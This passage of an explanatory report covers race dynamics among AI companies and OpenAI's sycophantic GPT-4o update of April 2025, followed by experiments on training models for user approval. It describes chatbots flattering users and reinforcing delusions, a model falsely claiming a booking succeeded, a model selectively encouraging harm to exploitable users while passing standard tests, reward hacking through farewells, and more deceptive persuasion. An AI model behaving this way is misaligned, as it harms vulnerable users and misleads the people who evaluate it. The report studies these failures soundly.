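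An invented example, much cruder than the published model, shows how the number of companies matters. Suppose that *n* companies split a fixed pool of resources equally, and that each company's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. The chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed, so spending 20% creates a 20% chance. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and every company loses 100 in a catastrophe.

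Each company settles on spending a share (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) on speed, because when all do so, none can do better by changing its own spending.

| Companies | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff for each company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

Companies spend a larger share on speed when they have more rivals. Suppose every company spends 20% on speed and one considers raising its share to 25%. In a two-company race, the increase lowers its expected payoff from 20 to about 19, but in a five-company race, it raises the payoff from −4 to about −3.3. Four rivals together win more often than one would, so the company has more wins to take from them by speeding up. The company itself also wins less often, so its own carelessness adds less to the overall risk.

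In the last row of the table, all five companies race even though each expects to lose 14, because dropping out would be worse. If one dropped out, the other four would still race, with a 27% chance of catastrophe, and the company that left would expect to lose 27. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size in their own model, above which companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that companies that would suffer from a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

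A binding agreement would help all the companies. If three companies in the example held their spending on speed to 10%, each could expect a payoff of 20 instead of nothing. But any one of them could raise its payoff to 25 by secretly spending 20%. A company might therefore sincerely ask for regulation while racing as hard as it can.

The result depends heavily on a large prize for coming first. If the companies in the example shared the prize equally whoever won, none would have a reason to outspend the others on speed. The result also depends on resources being scarce, so that money for speed has to come out of safety. In the published model, giving each company more resources always speeds up arrival. It can also make the outcome safer when there are few companies, but it makes the outcome more dangerous once the market passes the critical size.

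In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed. The results are therefore not forecasts, and are more useful for comparing two causes of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The companies compete for the prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90%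 of the gap, but its share depends on the order in which the two causes are removed. When Gan averages over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

In Gan's model, when one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, as Anthropic argued. In the Chicago model, however, a company that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. Anthropic may have lost some of that influence by giving up its pause commitment, assuming rivals had believed it.

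### Where real companies differ

AI companies release a model every few months rather than competing in a single race. A company whose launch slips by a week, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, loses some sales and attention but rarely the whole market. The race models therefore apply better to a contest for a lasting lead than to the ordinary launches that OpenAI's testers described.

In practice, each new AI company also raises money from its own investors and customers, whereas in the Chicago model a new competitor splits a fixed pool of resources into smaller shares. By April 2025 Anthropic had a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier, and it could spend that income on safety as well as on faster development.

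*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may launch too early when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait too long because each would like to learn from a rival's experiment before risking its own.

Gan's largest omission is leaving customers out of the companies' payoffs, because some buyers pay for caution. Peter Zaffino, chief executive of the insurer AIG, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had chosen Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing specific data sources accurately. A company that rushed out an unreliable model could lose a contract like that, so commercial pressure can also support testing.

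Commercial pressure supports some kinds of testing much more than others. An insurer that uses a model can check whether it cites the right document, and loses money when the citation is wrong. The insurer has no easy way to check whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most victims of such an attack would not be customers of the insurer or Anthropic.

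## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tried the update on real users and they liked it, so too little testing time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, although the company's testers complained that month of having only days to check o3. User ratings had also helped to train the update.

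### From demonstrations to return visits

Nick Turley began tracking ChatGPT's use in early 2023, when OpenAI's researchers still cared more about impressive demonstrations. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, and more people with similar backgrounds followed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after ChatGPT's success, OpenAI hired thousands of employees, many from large technology companies that try to keep users on their screens. By April 2025, return visits had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update.

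By then, user approval had become a sufficient reason to release a model. In August 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that, according to its *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". The company said that it wanted to explain exactly how the new version's answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

Some OpenAI employees had seen the danger in this years earlier. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and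 that some of the harm had been foreseen.

### Training on choices between two answers

ChatGPT sometimes gave a user two answers to the same question and asked which was better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that it did this millions of times a day. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, using a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

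One person who worked on the model described how this kind of training works. Engineers first train a language model to match users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons. They then use it to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, and the assistant learns to "max out the score".

In the standard version of this method, which LUPO may not have followed exactly, the scoring model gives each answer a numerical score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a user prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The flattering answer then scores about 0.4 points higher, and training pushes the assistant towards flattering everyone, including the 40% who prefer the frank one. Engineers usually limit how far the model can drift during training, which weakens this push but doesn't remove it.

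Schechner and colleagues reported that early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals (data on what users like) did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But people loved them, including on a public leaderboard where visitors compare models, and the number of daily active users jumped. One person who worked on the model called the jump a "wow" bump, and managers praised GPT-4o's contribution at company meetings and on Slack.

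The gap between the two results meant that OpenAI was improving something its capability tests didn't measure. Users could still have been right, since a science test can't show whether an assistant drafts a good email, and most people ask for help with emails more often than with physics. Some employees warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those signals in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular.

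### How a new signal tipped the balance

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improved memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks contain less information than a choice between two answers. For example, someone who clicks thumbs-up on an answer praising a business plan may never have seen an answer that pointed out the plan's flaws.

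OpenAI wrote that thumbs-down clicks were often useful, since they usually meant something had gone wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't explain what the primary signal measured.

The effect is the same as in the earlier invented example of accuracy and approval. This time, an accurate answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share *w* of the total weight and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are:

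- accurate answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins once 0.7*w* exceeds 0.2, which happens when *w* is above about 0.29.

| Weight on thumbs | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but this offers little protection against their combined effect. Using the same numbers as before, suppose two teams each add a new signal with a quarter of the main signal's weight, and both new signals favour flattery as much as the thumbs signal does. If only one is added, it makes up 20% of the total, and the accurate answer still wins. If both are added, they make up a third, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.67. Each team could test its own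 change, find nothing wrong and approve it.

Flattery can also appear in some subjects before others. On a mathematics problem, an answer that agrees with the user's mistake might score only 0.2 on the main signal, and it would then outscore a correct one only if thumbs ratings had a weight of more than about 55%. A model trained with a weight of 33% would still correct people's algebra while telling them that their business plans were brilliant, so tests of mathematics and coding would not detect the change.

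OpenAI's staff gave slightly different accounts of the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed to the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In its post-mortem, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs signal was therefore probably a major cause, but not the only one.

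### The decision to launch HH

Engineers had built many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety on some of its users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team then tried HH in a "vibe check" and said it felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

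Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never entered the formal review. In that case, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

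None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The omission was strange because the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching users' emotional reliance and models that mirror the people they talk to, but it had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

The people deciding whether to launch therefore had numbers in favour of HH and only the impressions of a few colleagues against it, and they went with the numbers. The programmer and blogger Willison thought the "biggest miss" was launching on the strength of automated tests and A/B results despite the vibe checks. OpenAI ran vibe checks to catch problems that its metrics might miss, so good metrics were a poor reason to set this one aside. This is easier to see in hindsight, though, since a company that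 held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would release very few.

Users came back to HH more often, which the thumbs signal didn't directly reward, so its win wasn't just an artefact of training a model on clicks and then counting clicks. The A/B test also influenced which version OpenAI released, since the company would presumably have launched another finalist if users had preferred it. It is less clear whether commercial pressure affected this decision. OpenAI needed growth to justify its valuation, but neither the employees' accounts nor the post-mortem mentions a rival's launch or a deadline that forced the company to release HH that week.

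### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle, so it made little effort to announce the update. The release notes described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

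Users immediately began posting examples of absurd praise. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law reported a more worrying example, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Saturday Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" ("glaze" is slang for "flatter") and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying' as users protest* (2025).

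On Sunday OpenAI decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery while it prepared a full rollback. This was quick to do but probably only a partial fix. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that sycophancy learned in training becomes part of the model, so a prompt can't simply switch it off. The rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours, with free users getting the older version first.

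Users' approval in the A/B test led OpenAI to launch HH despite the Model Behavior team's doubts, but public complaints led it to withdraw HH within days.

Users in the A/B test were probably judging compliments about their own ideas, while people on X were judging compliments to strangers, which are more obviously flattery. The people who complained were also OpenAI's most vocal users, and some were deliberately trying to get the model to say something silly.

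Public complaint is an unreliable safeguard against flattery, because people who believe ChatGPT's praise have no reason to object to it and may be enjoying the conversations. In March, before HH was released publicly, Altman and other leaders received many enthusiastic emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company first learned of the new behaviour from these emails.

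### Why the restored version also flattered people

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released on 27 March. It publicly described GG as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH, but GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding.

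The problem arose because OpenAI distributed all these qualities in a single model. It couldn't combine the better coding from March with the less flattering manner of an earlier version without training and testing a new version, and it wanted a fix within days. So OpenAI made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

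According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT remained sycophantic towards some people throughout the spring and summer. The rollback had removed the version that people were ridiculing, but a less obvious form of the same behaviour continued.

### Promised changes

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between personalities.

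Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, because people may tire of compliments or discover that the advice was bad. But developers who target it are still optimizing for approval. HH did well on both immediate preference and daily return visits. Some of the people ChatGPT harmed came back every day for hours, so a measure of lasting satisfaction could count them as successes.

The post-mortem of 2 May went further by changing who or what could stop a launch. OpenAI promised to:

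- treat sycophancy, deception, made-up facts and other problems of behaviour or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept at least part of the last promise. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June, it warned in the release notes of occasional drops in audio quality and of unintended sounds resembling adverts or gibberish. That month it also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Outsiders had a harder time checking the changes to training and launch decisions. At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI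 had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to avoid giving user feedback too much weight.

### Reported harms and the dispute over cause

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

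Journalists went looking for these cases, so the number of cases doesn't measure how common such crises were. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't measure GPT-4o's effect, because OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 came out and the sample would have included people who were ill for unrelated reasons.

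One of the three who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions in its final messages. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In its reply to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible and said Raine had misused it and ignored its repeated suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reported that the company counted more than 100 such suggestions and cited risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said it ignored their claim that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market.

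Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't have contributed to his death. If GPT-4o did contribute, the fault lay in versions that OpenAI considered normal at the time. OpenAI restored one of those versions at the end of the month.

Many more lawsuits followed. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order on coordinating such suits, lists the Raine case among them. In a separate *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o "to never say no". In June 2026 New York's attorney general demanded documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on its models' sycophancy, according to Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would respond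 constructively to an inquiry by several states and already had protections in place.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued in October, presenting sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The known record of the April update supports a less sinister account. OpenAI rewarded approval, failed to test for flattery and launched despite a warning, but nothing in the record shows that anyone there wanted a sycophantic model. Court cases could reveal internal documents that change this account.

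In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for better evidence of the chatbot's effects on people by studying 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. They had an AI model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. In over a third, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it otherwise did.

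The study shows in detail how a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots create one. Participants came forward because they or their families believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the study had no comparison group of people who used the same model without trouble. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, perhaps mainly because it was ChatGPT's default for so long, and the researchers couldn't identify the model nine participants used. They also found sycophancy and delusional content in chats with GPT-5. Romantic messages might prolong conversations, or people who were already deeply attached might both write such messages and talk for longer.

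Studies of medical records don't rely on volunteers. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them, and seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy.

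Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, although that period made up only about 57% of the time the study covered. This is consistent with GPT-4o being unusually harmful, but ChatGPT's audience also grew several times over, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about chatbots as the press reported on them. The records named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues stated that their design couldn't establish causation, and they probably missed patients whose doctors didn't record their chatbot use.

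OpenAI says it is still unclear how much AI contributes to these illnesses and whether the same people would have fallen ill anyway. Psychiatrists interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* also cautioned against saying that chatbots cause psychosis, though they thought they were getting closer to establishing a connection. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. On that view, pointing to users' existing vulnerability is only a partial defence, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many vulnerable people. Altman came close to this position in October 2025, when he said that people in fragile psychiatric situations could get worse using a model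 like GPT-4o.

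## Experiments on training models for user approval

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of HH's flattery came from the thumbs signal, but experiments can isolate the effect of user approval. Researchers have run them with paid volunteers, simulated users and, at Meta, users of a working chatbot.

### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

AI models take people's side more readily than other people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

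Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them, and assigned people to one version at random. Compared with the people it criticised, those it endorsed:

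- rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale;
- were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship;
- gave its answers 9% higher marks for quality;
- put their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. Neither using a cool, machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply weakened these effects, although people trusted the same reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person.

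However, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the critical model in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People were therefore rating a model that took their side against one that condemned them, and a good adviser usually does neither. The experiments had no neutral version. The 13% also describes what people said they would do, whereas OpenAI's A/B test of HH counted actual return visits.

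In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of an AI (one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them) and then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

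In another of their experiments, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three versions or to no AI, and those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. Their feeling of being understood by the AI grew over the three weeks. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would work best if people tired of flattery.

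The main contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). In their experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, people either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one prompted to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

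The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the reverse. People seem to have discounted the flattery and used the information. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people almost no closer together.

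These findings are consistent if people like validation only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near that point. If so, more flattery would raise user approval of a blunt model but not of a typical current one, at least for investment advice. People may want much more validation when they ask about something personal, such as a quarrel with a sister.

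### Training on simulated thumbs

An average preference can also hide a small group that rewards dangerous behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this problem five months before HH. They took small models that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users.

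Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The assistant learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed, because simulated users punished it for mentioning the error. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else.

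A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 80% of sensible answers and 10% of harmful ones, while gameable users give a thumbs-up to 20% of sensible answers and 90% of harmful ones.

| The model's behaviour | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
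| Harmful with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Training on approval favours the last row if the model can tell the two groups apart. In an A/B test, the change from 78.8% to 80.2% would look like a modest improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem in the trained models. When only 2% of users were gameable, the models scored no differently than before training. OpenAI's promise to add sycophancy tests to its launch process is therefore only a partial safeguard, since a general test may not include the kind of user the model has learned to exploit.

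No real people took part in the experiments, which is an obvious weakness. Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that harmful answers could earn approval, and conceded that one setting was unrealistic. They argued that their result matters as long as a few real users would approve of such answers.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI models to label 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one conversation in 1,300, the assistant's answers had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often by validating what the user already believed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could undermine their judgement. The study was observational, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, but the finding makes the simulated ratings seem more plausible.

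### From a heart to a changed model

Meta ran a similar kind of training on a real product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how the company used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, in its Meta AI chatbot. The process went as follows:

1. A user presses and holds an answer and chooses the heart. People did this for about one answer in a thousand. Meta chose hearts over thumbs partly because they were better at predicting who would still be using the chatbot in its second week.
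2. Engineers assemble a million examples of answers with the conversations that led to them, and mark each as having received a heart or not. They include extra answers with hearts, so that these make up 10% of the examples.
3. They train a smaller language model on these examples to predict the probability that an answer will receive a heart. That probability is the reward signal.
4. The main model writes four answers to a prompt. The reward model picks out the best one, and training makes answers like it more likely.
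5. The engineers do the same with separate reward signals for helpfulness and safety, each with its own prompts. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Meta trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

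| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The result in the last column was unexpected. Users often give a heart as they leave, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the main model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot replied with a farewell each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

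More generally, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Safety scores fell in both trained versions.

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at 280 extra hearts per million answers. For the moderate version, the plausible range is about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That range is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when one person could have sent many of them.

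Meta also tested the heart predictor as a launch metric. Across ten earlier models, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts during A/B tests. Han and colleagues proposed using the score to block any release that would reduce hearts, alongside checks for factuality, helpfulness and safety. But nobody had trained those ten models to score well on the predictor. A model trained on it may score well just because it has learned to say "bye", so the correlation may not hold for such models.

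The experiment is the best available evidence that user approval shapes models through the training signal, because training on real users' clicks changed a model, which then attracted more clicks. The aggressive version would have won an A/B test that counted only hearts. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version because they had also measured helpfulness and read the answers.

### How much of the blame belongs to user approval?

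Meta added one signal to a model that was already quite agreeable. Researchers disagree about where that agreeableness comes from. Many blame training on human preferences, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence of sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, and a failure to reproduce it in such models from OpenAI.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the versions their developers had published from each stage of training. After the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers, its sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the biggest later increases,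 nearly 12 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came after preference training, when the developers were rewarding answers that a computer could verify.

This is good evidence that a company can produce a sycophantic model without asking any user what they like. It is less informative about GPT-4o because the three developers used fixed datasets, while OpenAI kept training on new choices from ChatGPT's users.

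The preference for agreeable answers also varies with the source of the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score almost 42,000 examples from three collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by a margin of 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to a public voting site, and only 1.5 in a project that recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Much of this preference was harmless, since people liked agreement when they were right.

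The three groups differed most when the user had made an unsound moral claim. Visitors to the voting site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while participants in the values project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT users choosing between answers to their own questions are in much the same position as the site's visitors, so their choices are probably riskier to train on than those of the project's participants.

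*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory that could fit both results. Imperfect feedback biases the reward for or against agreement, and in the paper's experiments the direction of that bias predicted whether the model came to agree more or less. On this theory, preference training has no fixed effect on agreement, and a developer could measure the bias before training.

### Competing for an audience

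*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines training on approval when others are competing for the same audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

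With the second method, trained models beat their untrained versions in all three settings, though sometimes only slightly. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of comparisons, and Qwen's won only 50.5%. Another AI model then checked the messages for faults.

| Share of messages with the fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
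| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen, for example, wrote about four more misleading sales pitches across 1,024 products. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more readers while containing less disinformation.

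The paper's best-known figures make success and deception appear to have risen together more closely than they did. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% sales gain, the larger of the two, had a 5.7% rise in deception.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that the persuasion worked on humans, but we can't tell from it whether the misleading descriptions were the persuasive ones.

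Real competition between AI companies has not so far produced a clear increase in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. People in their experiment also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a much wider margin than the one between the ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots. This suggests that a company can win users by improving its model without making it more flattering.

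This comparison covers only first replies to users about whom the model had no information. Many of the worst reported cases involved long conversations, and apps may also give a model information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A company could therefore make its product more sycophantic by adding a popular memory feature, without changing the model.

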